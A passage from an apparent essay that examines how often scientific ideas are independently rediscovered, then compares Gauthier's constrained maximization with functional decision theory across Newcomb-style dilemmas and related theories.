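We would expect a long tail if some discoveries had a much higher μ than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 2 for half of all concepts and 0.2 for the rest. Once one person has discovered a concept, the chance that someone else also does is about 69% for the first half and 10% for the second, so a second discovery would favour the higher μ by a factor of about 7. But a concept may have a high μ because work on the problem tends to lead to it, or only because many people were working on the problem. The tail could also arise because one discovery draws other researchers into the same area, in which case the later discoveries are not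 independent of the first.

The measure doesn't test for independence either. Li and colleagues present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent discoverers of the double helix alongside Watson and Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray evidence before they finished their model.

The choice of reference can determine whether two papers count as the same discovery, as *Displacing Science* (2024) shows with Church and Turing. In one place, it has Turing's paper displacing Gödel's 1931 paper, which makes Turing and Church two discoverers of the same thing. In another, it has Turing's paper displacing Church's, which makes Turing a successor. *Displacing Science* mentions that human coders left out Gödel's paper as Turing's reference because it is in German.

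The larger difficulty is that the measure can miss matches between alignment theory and older scholarship. Li and colleagues included only journal articles, so they would have missed Gauthier's book and Kosoy and Appel's forum posts. They would probably have missed the match even if both had been articles, because authors who reach the same concept from different fields usually cite different work. Such pairs are the most interesting for judging whether a concept is natural.

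### Rates for ordinary and important ideas

A list of discoveries made more than once cannot show how common they are unless someone also counts the discoveries not on the list. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that counted both.

In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of those who replied, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, and 16% said more than once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If people were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%.

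Hill and Stein got a similar figure from much better records. Biologists who work out the structure of a protein normally deposit it in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. The deposits therefore show when two teams were working on closely related proteins without knowing each other's results. This happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

Other methods gave different rates. Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and that later papers in the field kept using. Of these 3,488 words, 5.6% first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery was closer to 2 or 3%, because one author may have written several of the papers. The US patent office used to hold proceedings to decide which of two applicants had invented something first. Ganguli, Lin and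 Reynolds found 1,329 decisions from these proceedings between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares these with roughly 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02%.

Clancy also applies such rates to an idea whose discoverer had given up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3% chance of publishing it in any year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years, which is far higher than Merton's claim implies. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, and he admits that it may not.

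Wars provide a rough check on whether discoveries are inevitable. If they are, scientists cut off from each other should still find much the same things. After 1914, scientists on each side of the First World War had trouble getting the other side's journals, and citations across the divide fell by 85% relative to their earlier share. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of the two sides' papers and found that the topics drifted further apart each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematics also diverged during the Cold War. When contact resumed, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on the kind of problem he had been stuck on for twenty years.

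But these averages cover mostly minor work. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information available before the research started. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy concludes that people often make a discovery independently if they can see beforehand that it will be important, and much less often otherwise. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being published each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years falls to 12%.

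This probably explains why Lemley, who studies famous inventions, gets such different results from Hagstrom. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley says that almost all significant new technologies had two or more teams working on them at nearly the same time. He and Hagstrom can both be right, since Lemley is describing technologies that everyone now knows to be significant.

Agent foundations doesn't fit either group very well. Its researchers think their problems are important, but so few people work on them that there are fewer chances for a discovery to be repeated. A concept that recurs there anyway may be one that people working on the problem are likely to reach. Checking this would require counting how many of the field's concepts have no precedent, which no one seems to have done.

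### Rediscovery decades later

Most of these rates concern people who made a discovery at about the same time. Merton used "multiple" both for those cases and for discoveries that someone repeated years later without knowing of the first. The alignment cases belong with the late rediscoveries, with a gap of about a decade for the quantilizer and 31 years for each of the other two main pairs.

A long gap between discoveries weakens the evidence even if nobody copied. If, using Clancy's rates, an important idea has a 10% chance of a new discoverer each year and an ordinary one 2.5%, a second discovery within a year is four times as likely for the important idea. Within thirty years the chances are 96% and 53%, a ratio of less than two, because ordinary ideas have also had time to recur. If natural concepts differ from others in the same way, a match after thirty years is weaker evidence of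 naturalness than one after a few months.

The gap also gives an idea more time to reach the later author indirectly, and that author may not know whether it did. Merton quotes Freud, who learned that the writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus had independently arrived at an essential part of Freud's theory of dreams. Freud believed that neither had known the other's work, but he also wrote that careful investigation tends to uncover "hidden and long-forgotten sources" behind ideas that seem original. Gauthier's ideas may therefore have reached an author who honestly reports never having read him.

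If the later author did not get the idea from the earlier work, the next question is why they missed it. Merton thought that many discoveries go unnoticed when they first appear, "lost in the noise", so somebody has to make them again. In that case, the later author is not much to blame, because the first publication failed to reach its audience. If the earlier work was well known in its own field, the later author's neglect is a more likely explanation.

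Evidence from patents suggests that inventors quite often overlook what they could have found. In 2000 the American patent office began to publish applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent. Lück and colleagues found that this led to only 5 to 15% fewer applications that overlapped with pending ones. Secrecy does not seem to explain the other cases, in which the inventors had not searched, had searched badly, or had known of the earlier invention and tried to patent a variation of it.

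Late rediscoveries can still support naturalness when the later authors came from very different fields. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the branching process, a model in which each individual leaves a random number of successors, to work by Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot in the 1840s. Francis Galton and Henry Watson found it again in the 1870s while studying how surnames die out. Several others found it in the following decades, as did David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam in 1944 while studying neutrons in a chain reaction. These people probably shared little except a problem with the same structure.

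A less flattering example comes from medicine. To see how well someone's body handles sugar, doctors give the person a glucose drink, measure blood glucose several times, and summarize the readings by the area under the curve. In 1994 Mary Tai published a mathematical model for finding this area. It divides the area into small segments, finds each one by elementary geometry and adds them up. This is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in a first calculus course. If the glucose reading at time tᵢ is gᵢ, the area is the sum of

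(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) × (gᵢ + gᵢ₊₁) / 2

over each pair of neighbouring readings. For readings of 5, 8, 7 and 5.5 after 0, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, it comes to 195 + 225 + 375 = 795.

The trapezoidal rule is a very natural idea, since almost anyone who had a few points and needed the area under them would join them with straight lines. It was also standard in calculus textbooks, where presumably neither Tai nor the journal's referees thought to look. Her rediscovery adds almost nothing to the case for the rule, which nobody doubted.

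Reinventing the trapezoidal rule as Tai's model did patients no obvious harm, because the sums come out right, but both names have stayed in use. Thirty years later, *The relationship between heart rate variability and glucose clearance* credits "Tai's Mathematical Model", chosen because it allows unequal intervals between samples, as the trapezoidal rule also does. *Effects of indulgent food snacking, with and without exercise training* reports the same kind of area from the same kind of test but calls the method the trapezoidal rule. Textbooks that use the older name also explain how far off the rule can be. Around a peak, the straight lines run below the curve, so the area comes out too small, and halving the time between readings cuts this error to roughly a quarter. A researcher who knows the method only as Tai's model may not know where to find this explanation.

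## Constrained maximization and functional decision theory compared

Tai's formula is the same as the trapezoidal rule, so she clearly reinvented it. Gauthier's constrained maximization and functional decision theory (FDT) are harder to compare because Gauthier wanted to show that even a self-interested person has reason to keep her agreements, while Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a general rule for making decisions.

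### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapted a story from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone, and the neighbour will help her if he expects her help in return. But she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, and she doesn't care what happens to him. Once he has helped her, returning the help would take effort and bring her no benefit. Both can work this out in advance, so he doesn't help her and each harvests alone.

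The farmer is what Gauthier calls a straightforward maximizer, someone who at each moment does whatever will benefit her most from then on. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as she expects to do no worse than if nobody cooperated. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier based his case for constraint on the same self-interest that led the farmer into trouble.

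Gauthier first moved the question from acts to dispositions. He argued that a person should have the disposition whose resulting choices she can expect to bring her the most utility. Other people will help a constrained maximizer in cases where they would refuse a straightforward one, so under the right conditions constraint is the better disposition. Gauthier then held that if a fully rational person's disposition is rational, the choices that express it are rational too. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this step the Inheritance Principle. If the principle is true, the farmer acts rationally when she returns her neighbour's help, even though staying at home would benefit her more.

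Gauthier argues that she can't choose to promise her help and then break the promise, though that might seem even better for her. To assure her neighbour sincerely, she has to believe that she will help him, and she can't believe that if she knows she will have sufficient reason not to. Of the whole courses of action she can actually choose, the best for her is to give the assurance and honour it.

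People could get around this by lying, so a lot depends on how well they can detect one another's dispositions. Agents are transparent if others can always tell their disposition, and opaque if others can't tell at all. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning others can tell better than chance but not with certainty. He needed to know how translucent people must be for constraint to benefit them.

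Let exploiting someone be worth 1, mutual cooperation u″, mutual defection u′, and being exploited 0, where u″ is larger than u′. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximizers and the rest are straightforward maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p. When a straightforward maximizer meets a constrained one, there is a probability q that he fools her into cooperating and exploits her. In all other cases both defect and get u′.

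A constrained maximizer gains u″ − u′ when she meets her own kind and they recognize each other, and loses u′ when someone exploits her. Her expected utility is

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer does better than u′ only when he exploits someone, so his expected utility is

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Subtracting u′ from both and dividing by rq(u″ − u′) shows that constraint pays if

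p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)),

which is the condition that Gauthier gives in his book. The first term on the right reflects the temptation to exploit constrained maximizers, and the second the danger of being exploited oneself.

If u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r.

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 3/4 | 2.3 |
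| 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 11 |

In an evenly divided population, constrained maximizers must recognize each other more than three times as often as straightforward ones fool them to do better. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, they average 0.43, against 0.40 for the others. If q rises to 0.3, they average 0.42 and the others 0.43. Among transparent agents q is 0, and constrained maximizers do better as long as they have somebody to cooperate with. Constrained maximizers who can't tell people apart always do worse, because the first term is greater than 1 whatever the utilities are.

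Darwall points out that this makes Gauthier's conclusion depend on an empirical premise. A person who is unusually good at seeming trustworthy has a high q of her own and may do best by exploiting others.

### The rule of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares start by observing that two things can compute the same function without affecting each other. Any two working calculators will give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, wherever they are. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both calculators "subjunctively depends" on the function. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. When a scribe in Paris writes down whatever the calculator shows, what she writes depends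 on the calculator both causally and subjunctively.

A decision procedure is a function that takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Someone who reasons exactly as the agent does computes the same function, and a good predictor has some representation of it. Functional decision theory treats the agent as choosing what this function returns.

The rule is easiest to understand beside the one for causal decision theory (CDT). Let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph of which variables depend on which, x what she has observed, and V the utility of the outcome. The operator do(…) sets one variable by hand and recalculates only the variables downstream of it in the graph. CDT selects the act *a* that maximizes

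E(V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = x),

and FDT selects the *a* that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*)).

In CDT the agent sets her own physical act, and only what the act causes changes with it. In FDT she sets a variable in her model that stands for the output of her decision function on the inputs she has. Everything that depends on that output changes as well, including a twin's choice or a prediction that somebody made yesterday. A CDT agent also uses the observation x to rule out the situations she now knows she isn't in, whereas an FDT agent uses it only to pick out which output she is setting, so she still counts what would have happened to her in those situations.

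Logic determines the function's output. If the function returns "cooperate" on some input, it could not have returned "defect", any more than 6288 + 1048 could have been 7337. An agent who compares the two outputs therefore has to imagine at least one impossible world, and philosophers have no agreed account of how to reason about such worlds. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. They take the graph of dependencies as given in their equation, and say that how an agent could learn the graph is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

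### Three dilemmas

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her twin, who reasons exactly as she does, sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who follows causal decision theory defects because doing so brings her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. An agent who follows functional decision theory compares what she gets if their shared decision function returns "cooperate" with what she gets if it returns "defect". She cooperates because she gets $1,000,000 in the first case and $1,000 in the second.

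A constrained maximizer who expects her twin to cooperate will also cooperate, but it is not obvious where she gets this expectation. The philosopher Richmond Campbell raised this problem in 1988, in a passage that Sobel quotes in *Constrained Maximization* (1991). Two constrained maximizers are each disposed to cooperate if the other will, but that doesn't settle what either of them does. An FDT agent doesn't have this problem with her twin, because she evaluates her own choice and her twin's together instead of first forming an expectation about what the twin will do.

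It is also unclear whether Gauthier's method favours constraint here. He has each person choose a disposition while taking everyone else's as fixed. If the agent becomes a straightforward maximizer while her twin stays constrained, the twin will keep cooperating, because the twin can't see her and still believes they reason alike. The agent then collects $1,001,000. Constraint earns her more only if the twin's disposition would have changed along with hers, and Gauthier's method leaves that out.

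Newcomb's problem replaces the twin with a predictor. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to leave box A behind, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time. A CDT agent takes both boxes, since her act can't change what is already in them. For an FDT agent the prediction varies with the output of her function, so taking one box is worth

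0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

and taking both is worth

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

The FDT agent takes one box. On these payoffs, that is the better choice for her whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

Constrained maximization doesn't strictly apply to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor isn't a partner with anything to gain from cooperating. Gauthier's test for dispositions does apply, and it gives the same two numbers. A person who was already disposed to take one box when the predictor examined her can expect $990,000, so by the Inheritance Principle she is rational to take one box. If she first considers the problem after the predictor has left, acquiring the disposition will earn her nothing, but an FDT agent still takes one box in that case.

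Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar test to show that their theory doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. They imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Someone who follows evidential decision theory chooses the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen, so she would refuse to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Now suppose a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments in advance, to take one box and not to smoke. She would accept the first, because it makes the predictor likely to fill the box, and decline the second, because it does nothing about the lesion. Gauthier's test would give the same results for the two dispositions, if one judges them by their effects.

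In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 once they arrive. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) has nothing to gain by paying. She knows this in the desert, so she can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver almost certainly leaves her there.

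The dilemma is Hume's harvest with a larger harvest, and here Gauthier's formula and FDT's coincide exactly. Take being left in the desert as 0 and a free ride as 1, so that a ride she pays for is worth 0.999. Let p be the chance that the driver recognizes someone who will pay, and q the chance that she mistakes a cheat for one. With u′ equal to 0, the second term of Gauthier's condition vanishes, since nobody can exploit an agent whose partner moves first. Paying is the better disposition if

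p/q > 1/0.999 ≈ 1.001.

For an FDT agent, the output "pay" is worth 0.999*p* and the output "refuse" is worth *q*, which gives the same inequality. The driver's actual ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99, so paying is better by a wide margin under both theories.

### A disposition or an output

Constrained maximization and FDT agree exactly about the hitchhiker only because just one person's disposition is in question. Gauthier's mixed population includes others like her, and what FDT implies there depends on why they are like her.

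Suppose that all the constrained maximizers run the same decision function as the agent who is deciding. If that function returned "defect", all of them would defect too and she would have nobody left to exploit. Defecting is then worth only u′, not u′ + rq(1 − u′), and for an FDT agent constraint pays if

p/q > (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′)).

This is Gauthier's condition without its first term. With the earlier figures, the threshold falls from 3 to 1. Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, which makes constraint worth 0.35. Straightforward maximization is worth 0.47 by Gauthier's calculation but only 0.33 by FDT's, so only Gauthier's agent defects. Gauthier's full condition applies to the FDT agent again if the others acquired their disposition in some other way and would keep it whatever she chose, provided they judge her by predicting what her function would return.

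In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel asked Gauthier what happens if an agent sees that other people's dispositions are not fixed independently of her own. Sobel thought this undermined a central part of Gauthier's method, which treats one person's disposition as the only thing that varies. FDT can be read as one answer to Sobel, because it includes this dependence in the calculation, but it requires the agent to know who else is running her decision function.

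Yudkowsky and Soares also considered a rule much closer to Gauthier's. Under this rule, an agent asks which other decision function would serve her best and copies its choice, instead of asking what would happen if her own function had a different output. They hoped this might avoid reasoning about impossible worlds, but concluded that it doesn't, because a predictor examines the function she actually runs. She still has to imagine what he would have predicted if that function had behaved like another one.

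Gauthier's farmer avoids the difficulty if she actually changes her disposition before her neighbour judges her. We can then compare two logically consistent histories, one in which she changes and one in which she doesn't. This solution doesn't cover cases in which the other party has already made up his mind, such as Newcomb's problem after the predictor has left.

The two theories disagree in a simpler case. Suppose the neighbour helps everyone at harvest time, never asks for an assurance, and would help the farmer even if he were certain that she would do nothing for him. A constrained maximizer expects him to cooperate, so she returns his help. An FDT agent sees that his help doesn't depend on what her decision function outputs, so she leaves for Florida without helping him. Gauthier might have trouble defending the constrained maximizer on his own terms. A disposition to cooperate with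 other constrained maximizers but exploit unconditional cooperators would yield more utility if others still accepted a person who had it. His inequality doesn't show this because it compares only two dispositions.

### Failed threats

In the cases so far, an agent has benefited from being someone who keeps her word, and keeping it has left everybody better off. A threat, like a promise, can work only if others believe it, but carrying it out leaves everybody worse off. Gauthier changed his mind about threats, and his later view differs from FDT's.

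Suppose a neighbour is thinking of letting his goats into a grower's vineyard, which would cost her 100. She can threaten to take him to court, where she would win nothing and lose another 50. If he thinks she won't sue, he will let the goats in. If he is sure she would, there is still one chance in ten that he does it anyway. Being disposed to sue costs her, on average,

0.1 × (100 + 50) = 15,

compared with 100 for being disposed to let it go.

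In a 1984 discussion of nuclear deterrence, Gauthier held that if a person rationally formed the intention to retaliate, it is rational to carry it out, even when doing so is pointless. By that standard, the grower should sue once the goats get in. An FDT agent would also sue, because the output "sue on finding goats" keeps them out nine times in ten.

Gauthier revised the view of his earlier paper in *Assure and Threaten*. As Parfit (2001) states it in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the revised view is that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. The grower should not carry out her threat, because she stands to lose 150 in all after making it and would have lost only 100 without it. The hitchhiker in the city meets the condition, because paying leaves her $1,000 poorer but she would probably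 be dead without the disposition to pay.

Under this revision, a grower who knows that she would drop the matter can't sincerely threaten to sue, so the goats come in every time. Gauthier accepts this drawback. Early in the paper he says that he will have to conclude, "alas", that no account of reasons can guarantee that a person who acts on them successfully can always expect her life to go as well as possible. An FDT agent avoids this concession by doing something in the unlucky case that everyone can see is bad for her.

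Parfit doubted that Gauthier's repair was stable. He imagines two people alone on an island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. She protects herself by becoming someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Under Gauthier's first view, she should refuse and die. The revised view seems to let her hand over the coconut. But if her disposition once saved her life, as Parfit then supposes, it has on balance made her life go better, and the revised view also requires her to refuse.

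An FDT agent who couldn't tell the lapse from an ordinary threat would refuse too, if lapses were rare enough. If she could tell the difference, she would hand over the coconut, because this threat did not depend on how she would respond. Under Gauthier's revised condition, that difference doesn't matter, because only the disposition's total effect on her life counts.

### Whether Parfit's objection works against both theories

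Parfit's general objection is that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He took his best example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. Under the drug, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them is surely irrational, even though taking the drug was rational. Parfit argues that Gauthier has to call the burning rational because it comes from an advantageous disposition.

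Darwall suggests that Gauthier could reply that the Inheritance Principle covers dispositions to choose according to some principle, and a drugged man isn't following one. FDT has a simpler reply. The robber has watched the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the robber's behaviour doesn't depend on whether the manuscripts burn, and an FDT agent has no reason to burn them.

Parfit had a better argument, about temporary dispositions. Gauthier had compared only permanent ones, but perhaps trustworthiness is in a person's interest while she is negotiating an agreement and not while she is keeping it. If she could drop it just long enough to break a promise in secret, she would do better. FDT seems to deal with this objection better than Gauthier did. If the farmer could drop her trustworthiness on the morning of her neighbour's harvest, then her decision procedure is one that drops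 it, and a neighbour who reads her well will have foreseen that. She therefore gains nothing by treating her trustworthiness as separate from that procedure.

Gauthier began from the standard theory that an act is rational if it maximizes the agent's expected benefit. He argued that, under this theory, people should replace it with his own. Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, it is irrelevant that people should switch under it.

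The same dilemma threatens part of the case for FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a CDT agent with advance notice of such problems would commit herself to acting as FDT requires, and that a theory that gives people reason to abandon it is unlikely to be correct. But if CDT is correct, having good reason to become an FDT agent doesn't make FDT correct. Some causal decision theorists accept that a rational person would bind herself in advance, but would follow CDT when the time came if she hadn't.

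Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their whole case on this argument, which they say gets its force from the greater utility that FDT agents obtain. Darwall showed how Gauthier could make a similar move, by treating the ideal of a rational person as basic and the choice between dispositions only as an illustration. But Darwall objects that Gauthier then defines the rational person by the utility her disposition brings. If utility makes a disposition rational, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also directly decide whether an act is rational, which leads back to the straightforward maximizer.

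I find no exact counterpart

 to this objection in FDT, which doesn't rate one thing by its utility and let another inherit the rating. An FDT agent maximizes expected utility over the outputs she is choosing between. She differs from a CDT agent only in what she thinks would have been different if she had chosen otherwise. The dispute therefore shifts to whether she is right about that.

### MacAskill's critique of functional decision theory

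The philosopher William MacAskill pressed this question in 2019, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. In his main example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if they take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Even though she left a note explaining that she had predicted the agent would take the right box, an FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death.

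MacAskill objects that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one. His case is structured much like the failed threat. An FDT agent compares a certain loss of $100 with a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning, and goes left unless burning is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. In 1984, Gauthier would have had to agree with her. Under his revised view, she pays the $100 because she can see that her disposition to go left has made her life worse.

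Abram Demski, who defends FDT, replied in the comments that the agent is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour and lost. He argued that the loss doesn't show the bet was foolish, and that the problem's description makes the situation almost impossible for someone who goes left. This is the best reply available, but it works only for readers who already think a choice should be judged as it looked before the outcome was known. Unlike the gambler, who can't take back her bet, the agent in front of the boxes can still go right. Another commenter pointed out that the case is underdescribed. If the predictor simulated an agent who saw no bomb, someone who does see one knows that the prediction has already failed, so even an FDT agent should go right.

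MacAskill also revives Parfit's distinction. He would use CDT to assess both acts and characters, and say that defecting is the right act while a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Demski answers that defenders of FDT reject this separation. Neither adds much to what Parfit and Gauthier had said, and the disagreement is still about whether the standard for judging an agent should also govern what she does.

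MacAskill's other objections have no real precedent in the debate over Gauthier, because they concern the dependence that FDT added. A predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. An FDT agent would then apparently take both boxes, because the predictor isn't computing anyone's decision function, though the reason for taking one box seemed to have nothing to do with how the predictor works. There may also be no fact about which function a physical system computes. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where an ordinary one shows none, and no sign where an ordinary one shows a minus. The two calculators compute the same function if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, but not if it has its usual meaning.

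Demski accepts that defining this dependence is a serious problem, and argues that CDT will face a version of it too. Gauthier's theory mostly avoids the problem, because a neighbour who judges a farmer by her face or past behaviour doesn't have to be running her decision procedure, as long as her disposition causes the evidence he relies on.

Both theories have trouble when several agents have to coordinate. Sobel described problems in which constrained maximizers, especially transparent ones, might be unable to reach a decision, and prisoner's dilemmas in which they would defect as straightforward maximizers do. FDT gives a clear answer for exact twins, but its equation doesn't show how two agents with different decision functions should settle on one of several good arrangements. Demski's clearest defence of the approach covers single-player problems, and he says it doesn't address games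 with several players.

### How far the two ideas are the same

Constrained maximization and functional decision theory are equivalent in the hitchhiker's situation, where one party decides whether to help by predicting what the other will do later. Given the same chances of detection, both lead to the same inequality. This inequality rests on their shared idea that a person should now do what she would have wanted others to predict she would do. Gauthier reached this idea by reasoning about dispositions, and Yudkowsky and Soares reached it by reasoning about functions. The equivalence holds even when both theories are stated precisely.

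The match doesn't extend to the whole of either theory. The two theories give different thresholds in a population of like-minded agents, and different advice about a neighbour who would help anyone. They also disagree about failed threats after 1994, when Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* departed from his earlier view, which FDT resembles more closely. That paper is the one by Gauthier that Yudkowsky and Soares cite. Gauthier later moved further from FDT, which remains a theory of maximizing expected utility. Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected papers, recounts that he gave up the requirement that rational acts maximize the agent's utility. He came to think that rational people aim at outcomes where no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

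A constrained maximizer, unlike an FDT agent, returns the unconditional helper's favour, so FDT is neither a new name for constrained maximization nor a generalization of it. The two theories share only the inference from what a person would commit herself to in advance to what she should do when the time comes, and Parfit's objection to that inference applies to both.

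## Other routes to the same decision theory, and who had read whom

Since the 1980s, at least seven people besides Gauthier, Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed something like judging an act by the policy or disposition behind it. If they had all reached the idea separately, it would have much better support than a single match can give it. But several of them had read one another, and all of them knew Newcomb's problem.

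### Greene's grouping

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, grouped some of these theories under the name "success-first." Defenders of causal and evidential decision theory start with an account of expected utility and accept whatever results follow, whereas a success-first theory starts with the results. Greene compares the decision theorist to a pharmacologist testing treatments, because both have to decide what to vary, though the decision theorist's trials are thought experiments. If she varies the act in Newcomb's problem and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If she varies the theory that the agent follows, starting before the prediction, agents whose theory recommends one box usually leave with $1,000,000 and the others with $1,000. Greene thinks the two sides disagree about which of these to vary, and that the definition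 of expected utility is a distraction.

To make the trial fair, Greene gives the agents accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and nobody rewards or punishes them just for holding a theory. A demon who kills causal decision theorists is therefore not evidence against their theory. Under these conditions, Greene expects agents who follow a good theory to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion case. He also wants them to take one box when both boxes are transparent and they can see the million, a case in which causal and evidential decision theorists both take the extra $1,000.

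Greene puts Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham in this group. He finds none of their theories entirely satisfactory and suggests that functional decision theory (FDT) might solve a problem they leave open. As Greene restates him, Gauthier says an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximized her expected utility at some earlier time. The rule as restated doesn't specify which time, and in Newcomb's problem the best plan changes once the predictor has left. Several of the other theories differ from Gauthier's, and from FDT, mainly in how they settle the question of timing.

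### What the other authors proposed

The philosopher Edward McClennen started from plans that people make and later don't want to carry out. His resolute chooser, described at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), chooses the best plan and then carries it out. If she hears about Newcomb's predictor in advance, she resolves to take one box and does so. In the usual version of the problem, though, she first hears of the prediction when the boxes are already in front of her. She has resolved nothing, so on Greene's reading she takes both, while an FDT agent takes one. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), McClennen also disagreed with Gauthier about what happens at the moment of choice. A resolute agent's preferences among acts depend on the plan she is following, so in keeping to it she does what she then prefers. McClennen thought it perhaps misleading to call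 her "constrained".

Justin Fisher set out to repair Gauthier's theory. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, his paper from the early 2000s, judges a disposition from what he calls the critical point, the last natural opportunity before the choice for the agent's dispositions to take shape. He thought that intuitions about cases favoured neither his theory nor causal decision theory (CDT), so he argued that his better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality. In Newcomb's problem, the critical point comes before the agent meets the predictor, so she takes one box. But if the predictor worked from a complete record of the universe made a billion years ago, nothing that shapes the agent's dispositions could affect the prediction. Fisher's theory then seems to recommend both boxes, while FDT still recommends one. Greene would probably not count this against Fisher's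 theory, because he thinks a prediction made before the agent's birth can test whatever produced her, but not her own decision theory.

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, came to the subject from physics. In *Good and Real* (2006) he asked how choice can make sense in a deterministic universe, and concluded that an agent may reasonably act for the sake of something her act doesn't cause. He later proposed a "metacircular" decision theory on the forum Less Wrong, and Yudkowsky answered him in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). The agent they discussed picks the action that, by her own system of inference, implies the facts she most prefers. Without some safeguard, this rule can fail when an agent can predict herself. Suppose she can choose a $5 note or a $10 note, and can prove that she won't take the $10. In ordinary logic a false statement implies anything,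 so she could also prove that taking the $10 would leave her with nothing. FDT's equation avoids this problem by setting the output directly.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the programmer Wei Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI with source code S and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The AI must choose an output Y. Dai proposed judging each Y by what would follow if S returned it on input X, without first using X to revise the AI's beliefs. Others therefore call the theory "updateless". FDT treats observations the same way, and the two theories agree on the standard puzzles.

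Any difference between the theories depends on which versions are compared. Suppose two copies of a program learn that they are number 1 and number 2, each must output A or B, and they win a prize if their outputs differ. An agent that chooses a whole policy can settle on "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2", but one that sets its output for one input at a time has no way to pick between A and B. Dai later moved to choosing policies, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that the preferred version of FDT does so too, although their published equation sets one output at a time.

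Christopher Meacham, another philosopher, was interested in agents who would gladly tie their own hands. His "cohesive" theory (2010) tells an agent to act as she would have bound herself to act before she had any evidence at all. She compares comprehensive strategies, each of which fixes an act for every decision problem she could face, and chooses the strategy *s* with the highest value of

Σ *ic*(*w* : *s*) *u*(*w*),

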